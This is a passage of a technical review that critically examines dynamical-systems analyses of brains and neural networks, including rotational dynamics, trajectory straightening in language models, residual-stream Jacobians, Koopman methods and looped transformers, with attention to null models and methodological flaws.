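In two dimensions, a skew-symmetric matrix has the rows (0, −ω) and (ω, 0). It gives the state (1, 0) a velocity of (0, ω), at right angles to the state, so the state circles the origin at ω radians per second. The restricted fit can only produce rotations, so jPCA returns them for any data. The evidence that the data rotate comes from comparing the restricted and unrestricted fits in step 5. If the restricted fit explains 60% of the variance in velocity and the unrestricted fit 80%, the ratio is 0.75, and rotation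 accounts for most of the variance that any linear system could explain.

A high ratio can arise simply because neurons become active one after another. Suppose one neuron is active at moments 2 and 3 and another at moments 3 and 4. The state moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and back to (0, 0), which is a loop, even if the two neurons are not connected. *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation dynamics* (Lebedev et al., 2019) re-examined Churchland's data and simulated simple neural responses. Rotations appeared when the neurons peaked in sequence and the order was similar for different movements. The dynamical account could still be right, because connections within the motor cortex could produce the sequence. But signals from elsewhere could also produce it, and rotations alone cannot distinguish the two.

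Later work has proposed several sources for the rotations. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* attributes them to waves of activity that cross the cortex and reach neurons in turn. It also lists the many areas where researchers have applied jPCA, including the primary visual cortex. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* reports that rotations also occur in the somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the body. It argues that a system correcting its movements through feedback would produce them too. In *Dynamical Motor Control Learned with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, an artificial controller trained by trial and error also developed coherent rotations.

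Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) had already built a more demanding control in *Structure in Neural Population Recordings*. They generated surrogate data that kept the recordings' correlations across time, neurons and conditions but were otherwise as random as possible. The motor cortex data fitted a dynamical system better than these surrogates did, so the three kinds of correlation do not explain the result by themselves. However, the surrogates do not preserve the time at which each neuron peaks, which Lebedev and colleagues hold responsible, so the control does not rule out their explanation.

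Principal component analysis can also produce oscillations that are not in the data. *Phantom Oscillations in Principal Component Analysis* (Shinn, 2023) showed that smoothness in the data is enough to produce them, as are time shifts between otherwise similar signals. In the random walk described above, the first component follows half a cycle of a cosine over time and the second follows a full cycle, although the walk itself does not oscillate. Ordinary cross-validation does not detect the problem, because another sample of smooth data gives the same components.

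A geometric finding should be tested against a null model that matches simple features of the data, such as their smoothness and the number of samples. Independent random numbers are too weak a comparison, since almost any recording is smoother than they are. The same applies to language models, where successive states can resemble each other for uninteresting reasons.

### Do language models straighten sentences?

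Successive frames of a film follow a strongly curved path in the space of pixel values. Vision researchers have proposed that the brain straightens this path so that it can predict the next state by extending a line. Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, tested the same idea in models trained to predict the next word. They treated position in the sentence as time, so that the states of successive tokens form a path at each layer, and examined whether this path is straighter in deeper layers.

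They ran 8,408 sentences of 6 to 19 words through five models of the GPT-2 family, ranging from 82 million to 1.56 billion parameters. For each sentence, they measured the curvature in each layer as the average angle between successive steps, minus the average in the first layer. In the largest model, which has 48 layers, curvature fell by roughly ten degrees on average from the early to the middle layers. For some sentences it rose again later, perhaps because the model has to turn its states back into words. An untrained copy of the model showed no systematic change.

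Larger models straightened sentence trajectories more. To separate the effect of training data from that of model size, Hosseini and Fedorenko trained a 12-layer model on four amounts of text. After training on one million words, the model barely differed from an untrained one. The drop in curvature grew with 10 million words and again with 100 million, but no further with a billion.

Two other tests connect curvature to prediction. The researchers gave a model the first three tokens of 5,815 sentences and let it add seven more, always choosing the most probable token. These continuations had straighter paths than the original ones. Sentences with straighter paths in the middle layers also tended to have more predictable words, measured by how often their three-word sequences occur. Both results could arise because common phrases produce straighter paths, since a model that always picks the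 most probable token will favour common phrases. Comparing generated and human sentences that are equally predictable would help to test this explanation.

The untrained model shows that the architecture alone does not cause the straightening. It does not rule out that training lowers the angle by making neighbouring states more alike, although greater similarity cannot bring the angle below 90 degrees. The absolute angle also matters for the proposed mechanism. When steps are equally long, extending the last step predicts the next state better than assuming no change only if the angle is below 60 degrees. A ten-degree drop would bring the angle below 60 only if it started below 70.

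*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) repeated the measurement in a newer and larger model, Gemma-2-27B, using 600 sequences from LAMBADA, a test of whether a model can use distant context. Straightening peaked in layers 15 to 25 and was weaker for random text, so the effect depends on the text as well as on the trained weights. But neighbouring states may also be less alike in random text, which would be a simpler explanation for the weaker straightening. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) connects curvature to how uncertain a model is about its output.

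The effect also varies within a text. According to *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026), straightening is concentrated at the last word of a sentence, and the largest change of state comes immediately afterwards. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) finds almost no persistence of direction from word to word at the layer used for prediction, and concludes that the model does not use the trajectory for its own processing. This finding is evidence against prediction by extending a line, at least at that layer, but it is compatible with straightening in the middle layers.

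*The human language processing system straightens natural speech* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from people. In brain scans of people listening to speech, trajectories were most curved in lower-level auditory areas and progressively straighter further along the cortical hierarchy. The method infers curvature from how slowly individual responses change. This connection is expected because slower responses make successive states more alike and so reduce the angle. It also means that "straightening" may largely be another description of slower responses, in brains and in language models.

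### The geometry of reasoning

Researchers have also applied these measures to the text that models write while working through a problem. *The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) recorded the final-layer state at each token for over 25,000 such texts from the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. The tasks were 7,473 school mathematics problems, 5,000 classifications of US Supreme Court opinions, 500 science questions and 164 programming problems.

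Anderson's main claim is that scale "crystallises" legal reasoning and leaves scientific and mathematical reasoning unchanged. For law, d95 fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger one. For science it fell from 237 to 235, and for mathematics it was 501 in both. But Anderson calculated these values from the states at the end of the prompts, before the models had written anything, so they describe how the models represent the questions rather than how the models reason about them.

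The value of 501 may also be an artefact. It occurs in three of the eight combinations of task and model. In all three, the reported ratio of this dimension to the typical dimension of a single trajectory is 9.82, which is 501/51. A program would give these numbers if it calculated at most 500 components for the prompts and 50 for each trajectory, and returned one more than the limit when those components did not reach 95%. Anderson does not mention such limits. If they existed, the constant value for mathematics would show only that both models exceeded the limit. The low values for programming, 115 and 92, are hard to compare with the others because 164 prompts cannot span more than 163 dimensions.

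Anderson also reports a "universal" oscillation, based on a cosine of about −0.4 between successive steps for every task and both models. The paper proposes that this happens because attention and the other part of each layer pull in opposite directions. But independent points give a cosine of −0.5, and a correlation of only 0.2 between neighbouring states gives −0.4. A final-layer state mostly encodes a prediction of the next token, which differs from one position to the next, so a value in this range requires no oscillation. The study has no null model, such as the same states in shuffled order, that would have revealed this.

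Anderson also trained a network to predict the model's last state on a legal text from its first state and first step. A separately trained decoder recovered the answer from the predicted state in 63.6% of new cases, ten percentage points above the baselines. This suggests that the model's state contains information about the answer before the model writes out its reasoning. It is less clear whether the geometry of the path contributes anything. A classifier that predicts the answer directly from the first state would be a useful comparison.

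### Detecting wrong answers

Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, asked whether a trajectory reveals that an answer is wrong. They gave a language model a question followed by one candidate answer and recorded the residual stream at every layer and token. They first tried simple measures of movement across the layers, some of which Fernando and Guitchounts had used in their study of the residual stream. Speed worked best, but no measure predicted correctness consistently across datasets. (Their "directional curvature" is the cosine rather than the angle, so a higher value means a straighter path.)

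They then trained an LSTM on the complete steps, h_(ℓ+1) − h_ℓ, which retain the direction of movement as well as its length. The LSTM received the first token's steps through all layers, then the second token's, and so on. They intended the subtraction to remove information about wording that stays constant from layer to layer and would not help on a different dataset.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the detector trained on ARC-Challenge (school science questions) averaged 79.3% on eight other benchmarks, compared with 70.5% for a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a single layer. Part of this lead comes from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, on which the detector scored 96.9%. This score needs explaining, because the detector trained on BoolQ itself scored only 85.1% there. Without BoolQ, the lead over the probe shrinks from 8.8 points to 4.2.

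Comparisons with other versions give mixed support to the idea that movement is what matters. When the LSTM read the states instead of the steps, it did better after training on ARC-Challenge (83.6%), about equally well after training on ARC-Easy, and worse after training on OpenBookQA (69.9% against 76.8%). A classifier that received the same steps without their order reached 73.2% after training on ARC-Challenge, so the order seems to help, but this classifier also had a different architecture. Training the same LSTM on shuffled steps would have isolated the effect of order. Damirchi and colleagues report neither this test nor one with an untrained language model.

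Knowing how a state moves may not be enough to tell what the network is doing. In the single unit h → tanh(2h), the state moves up by about 0.097 from both 0.1 and 0.834. In the first case it is accelerating away from the unstable fixed point at 0, and in the second it is settling at 0.958. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) makes this kind of argument about language models and proposes adding some information about location. Adding the whole state would bring back the wording, so the detector adds only two limited descriptions:

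- **Region:** which of 128 learned regions contains the state at the answer's last token.
- **Direction:** where the state points, seen from the origin, at six layers for each token of the answer, without its length.

The researchers trained the detector on one of six benchmarks at a time and tested it on the other five and two more. An item counted as correct only if the right answer scored higher than every wrong one. With Llama-3.1-8B, on benchmarks it wasn't trained on, the full detector beat the version that used only movement by 7 to 12 points and a linear probe by 10 to 21. It also did best on average with two Qwen models.

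Movement alone gave weaker results here than in the study by Damirchi and colleagues. It beat a probe on the best layer for five of the six training sets with Llama, but was about level with the probe on Qwen2.5-14B (68.6% against 68.8%) and behind it on Qwen3-30B-A3B (71.6% against 74.1%). The table shows average accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks after training on ARC-Challenge with Llama-3.1-8B. The two studies used different sets of benchmarks, so only comparisons within a column are reliable.

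| What the detector reads | Damirchi and colleagues | *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction* |
|---|---|---|
| State at one layer (linear probe) | 70.5% | 64.1% |
| Steps, in order | 79.3% | 63.2% |
| Steps, without order | 73.2% | – |
| States at all layers, in order | 83.6% | – |
| Steps, region and direction | – | 75.2% |

The later study controls better for simple explanations. The movement detector still performed worse when made four times as wide, so the advantage does not come from extra capacity. The region and direction descriptions also revealed much less about an answer's wording than the full state did. The researchers excluded two popular benchmarks because always choosing the shortest answer scored 88.8% on one and 95.9% on the other. On the benchmarks they kept, this rule scored below chance, for example 3.8% on OpenBookQA, where chance is 25%. Ties may explain part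 of that, since they count as errors, but correct answers may also tend to be longer. Testing a rule that always picks the longest answer would show whether they are.

The study still has no shuffled or untrained null model. An untrained language model would be especially informative because its states reflect the words of an answer but contain no learned information about whether the answer is true. If a detector trained on those states also transferred to new benchmarks, it would have to rely on wording.

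The detector's success also depends on the kind of error. On FACTOR-news, where each wrong option changes one fact in a correct text, the full detector chose correctly in 58.2% of cases. Using movement alone, it was right in 44.9%. Choosing the option that the language model gave the highest probability was right in 72.3%, but this method was the weakest on the reasoning benchmarks, where it averaged 55.1%.

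In both studies, the detectors judge answers supplied with the question, and most of these answers contain no written reasoning. The detectors therefore identify wrong answers, not faulty steps in a model's own reasoning. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) examines trajectories from before the model gives its answer. It finds a strong signal of whether the reasoning will lead to the truth, but the form of the signal varies with the kind of step, such as making a plan or recalling a fact. A single linear probe for all steps is therefore not optimal.

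## Treating the layers of a transformer as time

Layer ℓ updates the residual stream by h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + f_ℓ(h(ℓ)). This update resembles Euler's method for simulating a continuous system, in which each step adds the current velocity multiplied by a short time interval. Damirchi and colleagues use this resemblance to justify treating the layers as a trajectory.

The resemblance is weak evidence that a smooth flow underlies the layers, because any update rule F can be written as h + (F(h) − h). Even when there is an underlying flow, large steps can depart from it. For the system dx/dt = −x, which decays to zero, Euler's method with a step of 0.1 gives 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. With a step of 2.5, it gives 1, −1.5, 2.25 and grows in magnitude without limit.

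The rule also changes from layer to layer, which is why *Chaos in reason* (2026) describes the trajectory through the layers as non-autonomous. A fixed point of one layer therefore has no special importance for the next.

Another problem is that attractors are defined by what happens when an update repeats forever, and a model has only a few dozen layers. If every layer multiplied a disturbance by 0.98, 52% of it would remain after 32 layers, although it would vanish if the layers continued forever. In a finite stack, one can measure whether two states move closer together from one layer to a later one. This property, called contraction, is weaker than the existence of an attractor.

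### Tokens as particles

Mathematicians have taken the analogy furthest by changing the model until the difficulties disappear. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, treat the vectors at the different positions as particles that attract one another. They make the following assumptions:

- Time is continuous and can run forever.
- Normalisation keeps every vector at length 1, so the particles move on a sphere.
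- The three matrices that control attention (query, key and value) are the same at every layer, and for most of the analysis all three equal the identity matrix.
- There is a single attention head, and the small network that follows attention in a real layer is absent.

Each particle x_i then moves according to

dx_i/dt = P( Σ_j e^(β x_i·x_j) x_j / Σ_k e^(β x_i·x_k) ),

where P removes the part of the motion that would take the particle off the sphere. The fraction is an average of all the particles, weighted towards those that already point in a similar direction, and β determines how strongly the weights favour them. Every particle therefore moves towards its neighbours. Geshkovski and colleagues show that in three or more dimensions the particles end up at a single point from almost any start, whatever the value of β. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023) had already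 proved clustering for fixed matrices in a related model without the sphere, after suitable rescaling of the particles.

If all tokens ended up at one point, the model would lose every difference between them. Geshkovski and colleagues explain that the tokens quickly form a few clusters, which then merge very slowly.

For two particles separated by an angle φ, the equation becomes dφ/dt = −2 sin φ / (1 + e^(β(1 − cos φ))). With β = 10, particles 10 degrees apart approach each other at about 9 degrees per unit of time. Particles 90 degrees apart approach at only 0.005 degrees per unit and need roughly 1,100 units to merge. If one layer corresponds to one unit, a 32-layer model would end long before they merged. The clusters that matter in practice would then be temporary, and the attractor would be irrelevant.

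The evidence from a trained model comes from ALBERT XLarge v2, which has the feed-forward part and several attention heads. As one paragraph from Wikipedia passed through the model's 24 layers, more and more pairs of tokens pointed in nearly the same direction, and extending the model to 48 layers increased the clustering. But ALBERT satisfies the assumption that every layer uses the same weights, which most language models violate.

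The simplified model also does not account for word order, so rearranging the input tokens rearranges the output in the same way. Each token attends to later tokens as well as earlier ones, whereas tokens in a model such as Llama cannot attend to later ones. Geshkovski and colleagues describe the mathematical analysis of the complete transformer as an open problem.

### Measuring the residual stream of Llama

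In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) treated the residual stream like a neural recording. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 passages of 100 to 500 characters from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. For the last token of each passage, they recorded the stream before attention and before the feed-forward part in all 32 layers, which gave 64 successive states, or sublayers, with 4,096 values each. They call each coordinate a unit, the term neuroscientists use for a recorded cell.

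Fernando and Guitchounts first correlated each unit's value at one sublayer with its value at the next, across the 1,000 passages. The correlations exceeded 0.8 even in the earliest layers and rose with depth. Attention changed the values less than the feed-forward part did. They found this continuity surprising because the residual stream has no privileged basis: the architecture gives the individual coordinates no special role.

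However, a running sum would behave this way in any basis. If every sublayer added an independent random amount of the same typical size to a unit, the correlation between the unit's value after ℓ additions and its next value would be √(ℓ/(ℓ+1)), which is 0.82 for two additions, 0.95 for ten and 0.98 for thirty. The addition in the formula for the residual stream is therefore enough to produce high and rising correlations.

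The speed of the state was roughly constant in the early layers and rose most steeply in the last third of the model, while successive states became more closely aligned. Both can happen because the vector gets longer. A vector that grew by 5% per sublayer without turning would move farther with each sublayer, and its successive states would be perfectly aligned.

Fernando and Guitchounts also report a sharp early drop in mutual information, a measure of how much one value reveals about another. They find it paradoxical that correlations rose at the same time, and suggest that the model reorganises its representation. A simpler possible explanation is an error in the calculation. Their printed formula adds up probability densities without multiplying them by the size of the grid cells. If their program did the same, doubling all the activations would cut the result to a quarter, although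 the true mutual information would not change. The error would therefore produce a drop when activations grow, and they report that the activations were growing when the drop occurred.

### What ten turns per unit mean

Fernando and Guitchounts claim that individual units trace unstable periodic orbits. They plotted each unit's value horizontally and its rate of change across sublayers vertically. To count the turns, they added up the changes in direction along each unit's path and divided by 360 degrees. The average was 10.74 turns per unit, compared with about zero when they shuffled the order of the layers. Many units spiralled outwards.

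This falls well short of the standard for periodic orbits because the full state does not return to its starting point, the rule changes at every step, and there is no multiplier. The turns also need no special explanation. The following critique is original to this report.

When a value rises, its rate of change is positive, so its point lies in the upper half of the plot and moves right. When the value falls, the point lies in the lower half and moves left. Any series that rises and falls therefore circles clockwise, once for each rise and fall. A count of 10.74 turns over 64 sublayers means only that a typical unit rises and falls about once every six sublayers.

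A random walk does the same. Suppose a unit's value changes at each sublayer by an independent amount drawn from a bell curve, and its rate of change is calculated, as is usual, by averaging the steps before and after. The expected turning per change of direction is then 1/(4√2), or about 0.177, of a circle. A series of 64 values has 62 such changes, so a random walk makes about 11 turns. Fernando and Guitchounts do not specify how they computed the rate. If they used only the following step, a random walk would make about 8 turns, which would still account for most of their result.

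The shuffle misses this because it probably destroyed a relation that holds by definition between any series and its rate of change. Fernando and Guitchounts randomly reordered the layers separately for each unit, 1,000 times. If they had then recalculated the rate of change, the shuffled series would have gone up and down even more often than the original and made about 15 turns. Their result near zero suggests that they kept each point's original rate of change and randomized only the order of the points. A point in the upper half of the plot then no longer had to move to the right.

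A better control would keep the actual steps between sublayers, flip their signs at random, add them up again and recalculate the rate of change before counting turns. The steps would still grow with depth, which is enough to make a random series spiral outwards. If a unit made more turns than the control, that would show that it reverses more regularly than chance predicts. An untrained copy of Llama would be a second comparison. The shorter conference version of *Transformer Dynamics*, also from 2025, no longer mentions periodic orbits.

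### Teleporting the state

Fernando and Guitchounts also tested whether the layers correct a displaced state. They found the two directions along which the states of all layers varied most and laid a grid, typically ten by ten points, over the plane those directions define. They then "teleported" the model's state at a chosen layer, replacing it with a grid point, and recorded how the state moved over the next 12 sublayers. The prompt was a single line of film dialogue, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that."

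They give conflicting accounts of which layers show recovery after a state is displaced, and only layer 7 does in all of them. The abstract of the longer paper places attractor-like dynamics in the lower layers, and its discussion describes self-correction as strongest there. In its results, however, states displaced at layer 0 often ended up far from the normal path, while recovery was better at layers 7, 15 and 23. In the conference version, states displaced at layers 0 and 7 moved back towards their original positions, while those displaced at later layers moved systematically but elsewhere.

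The displacement was also drastic. A grid point specifies two coordinates, and the researchers set everything else in the 4,096-dimensional state to its average over all layers. Activations grow with depth, so the late layers dominate that average, and a state displaced at layer 0 was abnormal even if its two coordinates were normal. A state displaced at layer 31, the last layer, had almost no sublayers left to recover in. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that the method may not show how the model responds to subtler changes.

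A better test would use smaller displacements in many directions, measure distances in the full space, and include an untrained model for comparison. For very small displacements, the Jacobians show directly how the displacements change across layers.

### Jacobians that amplify before they shrink

*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) calculates these Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. For OLMo, it does so at three stages of training, including step 0, before the network has learned anything. The untrained network is a much better null model than shuffled layers because it differs from the trained network only in its weights.

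Eigenvalues can be misleading across layers even when every layer has the same Jacobian. For example, both eigenvalues of the matrix [[0.5, 10], [0, 0.5]] are 0.5, so every disturbance eventually dies out. But the disturbance (0, 1) becomes (10, 0.5), then (10, 0.25), then (7.5, 0.125). It grows tenfold in the first step and does not fall below its original length until the eighth. Only a non-normal matrix can produce this temporary growth before decay, and in a stack of 32 layers the growth can matter more than the eventual decay.

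One measure of non-normality is the Henrici departure, δ = √(‖J‖² − Σ|λ|²)/‖J‖, where ‖J‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian J and the λ are its eigenvalues. It is 0 for a normal matrix and 0.998 for the example. In Llama, δ fell from 0.91 in the early layers to 0.47 near the end. For a large matrix of independent Gaussian numbers, δ is about 0.71, so the early layers are more non-normal than a random matrix and the late layers are less non-normal.

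The late layers score lower largely because they change the state less. Each layer's Jacobian is the identity matrix, which is normal, plus the layer's own contribution. When Fernando and Guitchounts removed the identity, the rest was strongly non-normal at every depth. Before training, OLMo's Jacobians were nearly symmetric in all but the first few layers, because the identity dominated. Training made them much less symmetric in the early and middle layers.

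Fernando and Guitchounts's measures do not support their description of the early layers as "rotation-dominated". A pure rotation is a normal matrix, so its Henrici departure is 0. The example matrix has a departure near 1 and no complex eigenvalues. In the early layers, as in this matrix, the inputs that are amplified most point in different directions from the outputs they produce.

Their other evidence for rotation is that about 98% of the eigenvalues come in complex pairs, but a random matrix has about the same share. By a standard result in random-matrix theory, an n × n matrix of independent Gaussian numbers has about √(2n/π) real eigenvalues when n is large. For Llama's 4,096 dimensions that is 51, leaving 98.8% complex, and for Gemma's 2,560 dimensions it is 40, leaving 98.4%. Adding the identity matrix doesn't change the number of real eigenvalues, because it only shifts every eigenvalue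 by 1.

Fernando and Guitchounts also used a very low threshold, counting an eigenvalue as complex if its imaginary part exceeded one millionth. An eigenvalue of 1 + 0.0001i qualifies, although it rotates the state by only 0.006 degrees per layer. Comparing the distribution of rotation angles with that of a random matrix of the same size would be more informative than the percentage.

### Composing the layers

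To follow a disturbance through the whole model, Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians of successive layers. The singular values σ of the product are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks disturbances along a set of perpendicular directions. They summarised these values as an effective rank, exp(−Σ p ln p), where each p is one σ² divided by the sum of all the σ². If four singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is 4.

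In Llama, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers together. In Gemma, it was 5.9 for all 42 layers. In OLMo, the full product had an effective rank of 326 before training and about 42 afterwards. This is roughly an eightfold fall, although the paper describes it as two orders of magnitude. The true fall may be larger, because the calculation kept only 512 directions, which capped the untrained value at 512.

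A low effective rank means that a few directions are amplified far more than the rest. It does not limit how many features the model can transmit, so it does not support Fernando and Guitchounts's conclusion that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions "survive end-to-end". For example, singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give an effective rank of only 1.2, although one direction is amplified tenfold and the other three pass through without being weakened.

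Fernando and Guitchounts then tested whether non-normality causes the collapse. They used Schur decomposition to write each Jacobian as J = Q(Λ + N)Q*, where Q is a change of perpendicular axes and Q* reverses it. Λ contains the eigenvalues on its diagonal, and N has entries only above the diagonal. In the example matrix, the only nonzero entry of N is 10. They set N to zero at every layer, which makes each matrix normal without changing its eigenvalues, and multiplied the results again. They also tried replacing N with random numbers of the same total size, and keeping N but choosing the axes Q at random.

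| Effective rank of the full product | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B, trained | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Jacobians | 7.1 | 55.5 | 5.9 |
| N removed | 45.4 | 314 | 39.3 |
| N replaced by random numbers | 215.9 | 349.4 | – |
| Random axes Q | 16.5 | 305 | – |

(The original values differ slightly from those above because they come from a separate calculation.) Removing N raised the effective rank about sixfold in each model, and doubling N lowered it further. Random numbers of the same size did not produce the collapse, so the arrangement of N matters as well as its size. In OLMo the collapse also depended on the particular axes, while in Llama it mostly survived when the axes were chosen at random. This is the best-controlled result in either study, but it concerns edited matrices and does not show how removing the non-normal part would affect the text a model writes.

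The Jacobians have a more serious limitation. Fernando and Guitchounts recorded each last token's state in a normal passage, but calculated the Jacobian by feeding that state alone into a separate copy of the layer, with no earlier tokens. When there is only one token, its attention weight is always 1, so the queries and keys, which normally determine where a token attends, have no effect. In a real passage, the token divides its attention among many positions, and a small change in its state also changes that division. They correctly argue that the token's position does not affect the calculation, but this does not address the missing context.

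The researchers also averaged the Jacobians over the 1,000 passages before multiplying them. If a layer multiplies a disturbance by 2 for half the passages and by −2 for the other half, the average is 0, even though the disturbance doubles in size for every passage. The product of the averages may therefore not describe any actual passage. The trained and untrained versions of OLMo went through the same procedure, so the difference between them reflects training. It is unknown whether the number for Llama would be near seven with normal context. In support, Fernando and Guitchounts cite Golden (2025), who linearised Llama 3.2 3B in a different way and found that a similar measure fell to between about 1 and 3.

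Fernando and Guitchounts also examined which units the layers amplify. They connected each unit to the 20 units whose activity correlated most strongly with its own, then divided the resulting network into communities. In trained OLMo, units that bridged several communities were amplified more than others in 24 of 32 layers, compared with none before training. The effect was moderate, and in Gemma it was more often reversed, with 13 of 42 layers amplifying such units less and 4 amplifying them more. Even in the untrained network, the communities explained more of the Jacobians' structure than random groupings did, so finding communities in a trained model is not evidence that it learned them.

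### One matrix for all layers

A Jacobian describes one layer near one state. Another approach looks for a single linear rule that approximates every layer. It draws on Koopman theory, which replaces a nonlinear rule for the state with a linear rule for functions of the state. For example, the rule (x, y) → (0.9x, 0.5y + x²) is nonlinear. If we also track z = x², it becomes (x, y, z) → (0.9x, 0.5y + z, 0.81z), which is linear. Most systems would need infinitely many such functions. In practice, dynamic mode decomposition approximates the linear rule by collecting pairs of successive states and finding the matrix that best turns the first of each pair into the second. The eigenvectors of that matrix are called modes.

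Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, applied this to seven Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and fitted one matrix per subject to the transitions between all layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the matrices predicted each layer's state from the true state at the previous layer with an average error of 18.4% of the state's length.

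Predicting no change is already fairly accurate, because each layer adds only a little. On five subjects where Kayal and Dashti compared the two, this baseline had an error of 24.5% and the fitted matrix had an error of 19.0%, a reduction of about a fifth. They describe the middle layers as nearly linear because the matrix explains about 99% of the variance there, but by their definition that corresponds to an error of 10%. Predicting no change would score just as well on a layer that changed the state by only 10%, even if the change were highly nonlinear. The matrix failed completely on the first layer and was less accurate on the last.

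Each of these predictions covers one step and starts from the true state. Kayal and Dashti did not test whether applying the matrix repeatedly could predict the state through the whole model. Errors would accumulate over those steps, as they did in the linearised sentiment networks.

The modes did identify the subject of a question. Kayal and Dashti used the 50 most important modes for each subject as its "fingerprint". They split each subject's questions into two halves and computed a fingerprint for each half. The closest match to a fingerprint from one half was the same subject's fingerprint from the other half 97% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. For 72% of subjects, the subject with the most similar fingerprint was in the same broad category, such as science or the humanities, compared with 24% by chance. Econometrics and computer security were close to machine learning, which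 could mean that the model processes quantitative subjects similarly.

It could also mean that the questions contain similar words. Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that they did not compare the fingerprints with ones that ignore the order of the layers, such as the main directions in which a subject's states vary. Such fingerprints might identify subjects equally well. The researchers also did not alter the modes to see whether the model's answers would change.

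*Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability* (2026) applies Koopman methods to a different problem, predicting whether training will become unstable. Kayal and Dashti describe fitting a separate matrix to each layer at the start of training and using the eigenvalues to make the prediction. Researchers can observe instability independently of the method, so the prediction is easier to test than a claim about how a model processes a topic.

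### Replacing many layers with a few

Having a different rule at every layer would be less of a problem if neighbouring layers did nearly the same thing. Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers*, tested this in transformers that process images. They compared the states at every pair of layers, and the layers fell into a few consecutive groups with similar states. This does not prove that the layers in a group perform similar computations, because states also stay similar when layers do very little. They therefore trained a replacement for each model, built from a few blocks that are each applied several times in a row. The replacement had to reproduce the original model's state after every layer as well as its final output.

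For DINOv2, a widely used image model, two blocks recovered 96% of the original's accuracy at classifying images with a linear probe, and three recovered 98%. In a smaller model, dividing the layers according to their similarity usually gave better replacements than dividing them at random. Jacobs and colleagues also found that swapping DINOv2's layers within a group preserved accuracy, while using a layer from another group made the model fail. The swaps are more direct evidence about the original layers than the replacement, which shows only that newly trained blocks can imitate them.

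The similarity depends partly on training. Some training methods randomly skip layers, so the remaining layers must work without them. Jacobs and colleagues found that in small models, skipping layers more often made the states more similar across layers and the models easier to imitate with repeated blocks.

Jacobs and colleagues then looked for attractors, which they defined by the direction of the state and not its length. This suits the residual stream, where a state can settle in direction while it keeps growing. States converged towards directions that depended on the class of the image, and they tended to return to their path after small disturbances. In the late layers, the updates were confined to a few dimensions. According to Fernando and Guitchounts's summary, dynamic mode decomposition gave eigenvalues inside the unit circle and close to the positive real axis, which indicates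 decay with little rotation. This is compatible with the complex eigenvalues of the language models' Jacobians, because Jacobs and colleagues fitted a matrix to averaged states, whereas a Jacobian includes every direction, even those in which the states hardly vary.

The replacement uses the same rule throughout each group of layers, so one could also apply a block more times than usual and check whether the direction settles. If it kept drifting, the convergence over the original layers would only have been temporary, like the clusters in the particle model. If it settled, that would establish an attractor only in the replacement, since the original model stops after its last layer.

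## Models that repeat their layers

Looped transformers repeat their layers by design, whereas Jacobs and colleagues had to train a replacement to get a vision model with repeated layers. Because a looped transformer applies the same block at every pass, fixed points, cycles and eigenvalues have their ordinary meaning, and a researcher can run the model for as many passes as needed to see whether the state settles.

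### The architecture

A typical looped language model has three parts. The opening layers run once and turn the tokens into a set of vectors, e. The repeated block, usually several layers, then updates a state h at each pass, starting in many cases from random noise. The closing layers turn the final h into predictions. In many models the block also receives e at every pass, which is called input injection. One pass is then h → S(h, e), where S is the whole block and e stays constant.

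The design is closely related to deep equilibrium models (Bai, Kolter and Koltun, 2019), which also feed in the input at each step. Deep equilibrium models define their state as a fixed point and use a solver to find it, while a looped transformer runs the block a certain number of times and may not reach a fixed point.

### Three models that settle and one that drifts

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 256 math word problems from GSM8K. Huginn and Parcae are looped models with input injection. The third, a retrofitted Llama, was an ordinary transformer until its developers converted it to repeat its middle layers. The fourth, Ouro, repeats all its layers and has no input injection.

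The researchers ran each model for 128 passes, treated the last state as an approximate fixed point, and measured how far each earlier state was from it. The distance fell quickly in Huginn, Parcae and the retrofitted Llama, but Ouro's state kept drifting.

This distance has to reach zero at pass 128 in any model, even one whose state never settles, so the useful evidence is when it falls. A state moving at a steady speed would approach its final position gradually, and a state on a large cycle would repeatedly move away from it. A rapid early fall with little movement afterwards fits a fixed point, although a state that stayed near a slow point for more than 128 passes would look the same.

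When the whole block has a fixed point, so does the state after each layer. Suppose that the block has layers B₁ to B_k and that a full pass returns X to itself. Let X₁ = B₁(X) be the state after the first layer. Then

B_k(…B₂(X₁)…) = X, because these are the remaining layers of the pass, and

B₁(B_k(…B₂(X₁)…)) = B₁(X) = X₁.

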